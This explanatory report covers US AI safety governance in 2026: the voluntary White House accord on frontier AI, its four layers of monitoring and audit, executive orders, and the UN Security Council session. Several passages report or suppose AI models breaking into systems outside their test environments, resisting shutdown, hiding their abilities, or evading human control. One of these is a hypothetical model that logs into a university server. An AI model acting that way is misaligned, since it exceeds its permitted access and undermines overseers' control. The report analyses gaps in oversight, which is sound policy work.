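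Hetzscholdt thinks it will be considerably harder to prove that a court may suspend a whole field of technology than to prove that AI is risky. He also points out that developers can have some control over systems they don't fully understand, as people do with medicines. In September, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* had already reported lawyers' doubts about such suits.

The companies can argue that California has already decided how to deal with catastrophic risk. Its governor vetoed a ban on dangerous releases in 2024, and its legislature chose transparency requirements instead a year later. The non-profits can answer that SB 53 adds to a developer's duties under other laws, so complying with it does not make a nuisance lawful. This is a good argument that they can sue, but a judge may still hesitate to order something stricter than what the governor vetoed.

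An order would also be hard to apply. A new model might be better at mathematics but no better at hacking, and the court would have to decide whether that made it "more capable". The order would bind only five developers, so it would not stop Chinese companies.

The companies also face a lawsuit with the opposite complaint. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a claim from September that four developers broke competition law by coordinating to slow AI down, possibly harming their paying subscribers. If the non-profits won their freeze, the companies would have a much better defence against such claims in future, because they would be obeying a court instead of making a deal with one another.

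## The White House Accord of September 2026

While states passed laws and non-profits went to court, the White House relied mostly on promises from companies. On 14 September 2026, President Trump called the fear that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax". On 29 September, he and leaders of six technology companies signed a short accord on AI safety. The companies agreed to monitor their own models, hire outsiders to check the monitoring, and report to a committee of directors. There is no penalty for breaking the agreement.

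### Promises, a duty and a repeal

The first promises date from July 2023, two months after the extinction statement. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed with the Biden administration on the *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They promised to have people inside and outside the company attack any new model more powerful than the best then available, to find its weaknesses. Testers would check whether the model could help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, whether it could hack or self-replicate, and whether it was biased. The companies also promised to protect their models' weights from theft and to share what they learned about the models' dangers with governments and one another.

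That October, Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* of AI made part of this compulsory. A company using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, the threshold California later adopted, had to tell the government and hand over the results of its safety tests. The order's definition of a dangerous model included one that could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". A binding federal document therefore included loss of control nine months before NIST left it out of the generative AI profile. Officials could read the test results, but the order gave them no power to block a release.

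Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, focused mostly on building data centres, removing rules and staying ahead of China. It did not restore companies' duty to report to the government, but it recommended that the government test frontier models for national security risks and fund research on controlling AI systems, partly because developers understand so little of how their own models work.

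Anthropic's Mythos model seems to have changed the administration's approach in the spring of 2026. The company considered the model too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected partners, such as banks and large technology companies. In early May the *New York Times* reported that the White House was considering a working group to oversee testing of powerful models before release. In a statement, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed this as an admission that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (Hardin 2026, *White House working group on AI*).

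On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed a group led by the National Security Agency to write a framework under which developers would give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised the order, Fortune (2026) reported, and Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed it with reservations. Early access is useful even without a veto, because if officials learn in advance that a model can break into a common type of server, they can start patching the government's own servers.

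By August, De Mooy (2026) had criticized the government in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* for keeping the framework secret. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published list of tests would help a company train its model to pass them. But without any published rules, outsiders can't tell what officials look for in those 30 days or what happens if they find it.

### A hoax, a ban and the polls

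The question drew much more attention after the public resignation at Anthropic on 8 September. Trump made his "hoax" remark six days later, the Associated Press reported. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence.

A ban goes further than anything the heads of the leading companies have requested. It would also need a definition that inspectors could apply before the banned AI existed, because people might be unable to enforce the ban afterwards. Legislators could avoid this problem by prohibiting an earlier step, such as AI that designs its successor without people. Most company safety frameworks already have a threshold for something like that. The main objection, as with any national ban, is that it would not bind developers in China.

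Public opinion is closer to Sanders than to Trump. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll, taken from 17 to 20 September, in which 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. In a Quinnipiac poll that month, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly.

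The polls are better evidence of distrust of AI companies than of support for slowing down. People can easily tell a pollster they are somewhat concerned, and support for slowing down might well shrink if the question mentioned China or new medicines. The 73% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll were judging the companies' conduct, which doesn't require a view on whether machines will take over. Trump also had to consider the election on 3 November, and his party already faced local anger over data centres' electricity use.

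### The appeal to the Security Council

On 23 September, at a meeting convened by France, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the United Nations Security Council for help in controlling their industry. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) listed Yoshua Bengio as the first speaker, ahead of Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face. According to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026), Bengio told members that AI companies themselves admit the risks are catastrophic, and called for governments to license frontier AI.

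"We could lose control of the future to AI," Altman said. Amodei said that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Amodei asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing, loss of control and misuse. Both men also warned against letting one company or country hold all the power that AI brings. Neither man gave a probability, and Amodei's warning was conditional, so their warnings are compatible with the much milder things both say about AI's benefits.

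Swartz (2026), in *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks*, sums up the executives' message as a demand for governments to step in because corporate self-regulation was no longer enough. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the executives, who he said were telling the world that "it cannot be left to them to prevent disaster". He promised to put control of AI at the centre of the G20 when Britain leads that group of large economies in 2027, aiming for a single set of global standards.

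The United States disagreed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". The day before, Trump had said the country would reject efforts to control the technology while trying to beat China, according to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026).

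China's ambassador, Fu Cong, raised different objections, warning against technology blocs that force other countries to take sides and against unnamed powers seeking "digital hegemony". He also wanted countries to promote open-source models, which would make Amodei's second request harder to meet. Inspectors can verify what a model does when it is kept in a few companies' data centres, but verification is much harder once anyone can download and retrain the model.

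The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, so the Council could impose Amodei's standards only if both allowed it. A smaller agreement looked more realistic. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two countries had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. This would be similar in spirit to Cold War crisis hotlines. It might stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, though it would not prevent a model from escaping.

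### Four layers on one page

Six days after the session, Trump hosted the company leaders for lunch at the White House. Amodei signed the accord for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which SpaceX owns. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, whose chief executive was giving the main speech at a product launch that day. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

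Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text, whose formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company agrees to four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor "the capabilities and alignment" of its models during training and deployment, and ensure that the models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
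2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problem they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. A committee of independent directors receives reports from all these people and ensures that somebody fixes the problems.

The monitoring is to cover "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". The table compares the dangers listed in the accord with those in the two earlier federal documents on frontier models.

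| Danger | 2023 commitments | Biden's order | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | yes | yes | yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | radiological only | yes | no |
| Cyber attack | yes | yes | yes |
| Models that copy themselves | yes | yes | no |
| Models that evade human control | not by name | yes | partly |
| Bias and discrimination | yes | yes | no |
| Human extinction | no | no | no |

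Two phrases account for the "partly". The clause on unintended access covers a model that breaks into another organisation's computers without being told to. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects this clause to a series of incidents disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in which models under test reached systems outside the test environment. The drafters thus included the kind of loss of control that had already happened. NIST's rule about evidence would have led to much the same result.

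"Alignment" could cover much more. A model that resists shutdown or hides its abilities is misaligned even if it never touches another company's server, so a conscientious signatory could read most of the loss-of-control problem into the first layer. Under the same text, a less conscientious signatory could argue from the words that follow that it only has to monitor alignment around hacking, biology and chemistry.

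AI that improves itself is a more surprising omission. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) put this first among the warnings surrounding the Security Council session, and it was a main reason for Amodei's call to slow down. None of the four layers limits how far a company may let its models design their successors. The layers also do not address the use of obedient AI to seize power, though a pact between a president and six executives would be unlikely to cover that.

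Despite its official name, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence concerns AI in general, as *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains. On the day of the signing, Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he also asked Congress to write the new term into law. If Congress agreed, the term would legally cover all AI, and Sanders would need a different one for the superintelligence he wants to ban.

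### Who could stop a release

The accord's four layers closely resemble the way American companies check their accounts. Managers run financial controls, an internal team tests them, and an outside auditor examines them and reports to a committee of independent directors. That system works fairly well because Congress strengthened it after the fraud at Enron. Accounting rules come from outside the company, a regulator inspects the auditors, and a chief executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. The accord has no equivalent of any of these three safeguards.

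Accounting rules matter most here, because an auditor needs a standard to audit against. Under the third layer, the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. Suppose that Norda, the invented company from the European example, signs the accord. During testing of a new model, its monitoring software detects that the model has logged in to a university's server. The internal team confirms that the alarm worked and asks for a fix, and the engineers block that server's address. Months later, the auditor finds that the controls operated as intended, because the alarm sounded, the team responded and the engineers acted. Nobody had to ask whether the model would try a different server, and Norda may have released it before the audit.

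No one in this chain has an explicit power to stop the release. The directors' committee comes closest. It has to ensure that problems get fixed, and a board can normally overrule its chief executive, so a determined committee could insist on delaying a launch. But none of the four layers requires problems to be fixed before release, and at Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes and could replace directors who resisted him. Government officials have no role in any of the layers. Under the system Amodei proposed in June, the government could have blocked a model that failed its tests.

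On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal warnings about security months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. Staff in that position would benefit from an internal team with real authority and a direct line to independent directors. However, OpenAI already had a board committee responsible for safety, and the break-ins happened anyway. Such committees might help, but they might also fail because they can act only on the information that reaches them.

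The second layer, a team that checks whether the controls work, may be the most useful. Such a team would be new at some developers, since seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues graded scored zero on internal audit. Because the team would be there every day, it could find faults early.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. When asked about AI that does harm, Trump said the authorities would "nab" those responsible, and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball finds it notable that he left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive the public. A company that advertises its compliance with the accord while ignoring it might be deceiving its customers, so the FTC could give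 the promises some legal force. But the agency's leaders answer to Trump, who prefers that companies police themselves.

### From a charter to two deadlines

At the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which adopted its charter later that month (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Clayton ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, so he knows how the four layers work in finance and what the law adds to them. One of the three vice-chairs is Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the FTC in 2025.

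Trump's own remarks became less hostile to safety measures but no less hostile to laws. In early November, news agencies reported him saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The two statements are consistent if by guardrails he meant measures that companies adopt themselves. They are hard to reconcile with the word "hoax", since guardrails imply a real danger, though he may have been thinking of hackers and criminals rather than extinction.

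The accord set no dates. The task force met the six companies on 3 December to agree on some, and the White House published them that evening. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post) and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) give the details.

| By | Each company will |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls |
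| 31 January 2027 | set its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "aim" to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check, because by New Year a journalist can ask each company for the name of its auditor. The order is a little odd, because the auditors are due a month before the standards they will presumably audit against, and the committees may meet before the auditors have found anything. Stan points out that the audits have no deadline. A company could hire an auditor on time, hold its board meeting and release several models before anyone outside had finished checking its controls.

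The "minimum" is also weaker than it could be, because each company writes its own internal standards and six companies could have six different minimums. However, the companies agreed in the accord to meet regularly and establish common standards and best practices, which would help if the results were public. Such meetings carry some legal risk, as the competition lawsuit against four of the developers shows.

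The White House also changed a word. The accord bars models from accessing systems in "unintended" ways, while the December statement refers to "unexpected" ways. This may be loose drafting, but read literally, the December wording would excuse a company that had expected the behaviour. After the incidents of 2026, every developer ought to expect its agents to attempt such access occasionally, and Anthropic has warned its investors about it.

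The meeting's one other subject was recent discoveries by AI companies that bear on the security of encryption. Officials and companies repeated the government's view that these do not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Government and developers had assessed a specific new danger together within days, which is roughly what the task force's supporters would hope for. This worked without legal compulsion, although in this case the companies had no obvious reason to hide what they had found.

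### The case for self-policing

Supporters can fairly say that the accord is quick, since the six companies should have auditors about three months after signing. Legislation has been slower. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that consensus had been elusive and that advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals from the House's task force on AI. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules on the most capable models more than five years later. Even Illinois will not require audits until 2028.

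*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, which favours limited government, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. A voluntary standard is also easier to correct than a law. If the first audits measure the wrong thing, six companies can change them at their next meeting, whereas a legislature might need years.

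Trump argued that outsiders would lack the expertise to examine the models. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters. "They're very complex." Few people outside the companies understand frontier models well, but the British government's institute has found ways round the safeguards of every system it tested, so public employees can evidently do the work if a government hires the right ones. Trump's own June order also assumes that the National Security Agency can learn something useful from a model in 30 days. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published that same month, argues that the federal government has abilities "no private company can replicate", including classified intelligence and expertise in weapons defence. A company testing whether its model could help build a chemical weapon may not know which details are dangerous,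 but government specialists do.

Rivalry with China is the argument Trump uses most. It is a strong argument against a long pause by American developers alone, since each month they stopped would take about a month off their lead, but it is much weaker against inspection. Suppose American models are six months ahead, and the law makes every company wait 30 days for government testers before a release. If engineers keep working on the next model during the wait, each release comes a month later than it otherwise would, but the delays do not accumulate, so the lead in released models falls only once, from six months to five. A president might still consider that too much to lose. But an outside audit that takes place alongside normal development, as in the accord, causes even less delay, and making it compulsory would not make it slower.

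When the companies addressed the Security Council on 23 September, Amodei asked governments for common standards. On 29 September he signed a document that leaves each company to write its own. He can defend this, because signing a weak agreement does not prevent anyone from asking for a stronger one. He told reporters that the accord was only "a start", Zuckerberg used the same phrase, and the text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. But David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented the accord as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, which sounds more like a final step. A voluntary agreement can help politicians write a law by showing which checks are practical, but it can also give them an excuse for not passing one.

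People who think the warnings are exaggerated have reason to dislike the arrangement too, because it gives the six companies an official setting in which to write standards that smaller rivals may later have to meet. This is much what one would expect from Andreessen's story of the bootleggers. The companies giving the warning also decide what counts as passing the test, so if the danger is large, the government has left it to firms that are racing one another.

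Executives and investors in AI were among the largest individual donors in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Trump. Brockman and his wife together gave $25 million. These donations make it harder for the 73% who distrust the companies to believe that the government will be strict with them. But they do not show that anyone bought a lenient accord, since Trump had opposed regulation for years, and Anthropic, which he has treated as an opponent, got the same terms as OpenAI.

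Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, thinks the only way to reduce the risks is to change the race through regulation and "robust legal liability". He argues that the American people now bear the costs of developers' unsafe decisions. Liability doesn't require officials to understand the models, because a company that expects to pay for damage has its own reason to prevent it. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and the plaintiffs argue that the company cannot excuse itself by saying that its agents acted autonomously. Liability would work quite well for break-ins, where victims can sue and the company can afford to pay, but it works badly for the disasters that Altman and Amodei described at the United Nations. No company could pay for such a disaster, and a company that can lose only what it owns has too little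 reason to avoid much larger losses.

Only checks before release can help with such disasters, so it matters a good deal which auditors the companies hire by 31 December. An organisation such as METR or Apollo Research, which has experience testing frontier models for dangerous behaviour, might notice that Norda's engineers had blocked one server without fixing the underlying problem. An accountancy firm would be more likely just to confirm that the engineers had completed the required form. The companies may hire either kind of auditor, and none of the four layers requires them to publish the findings.
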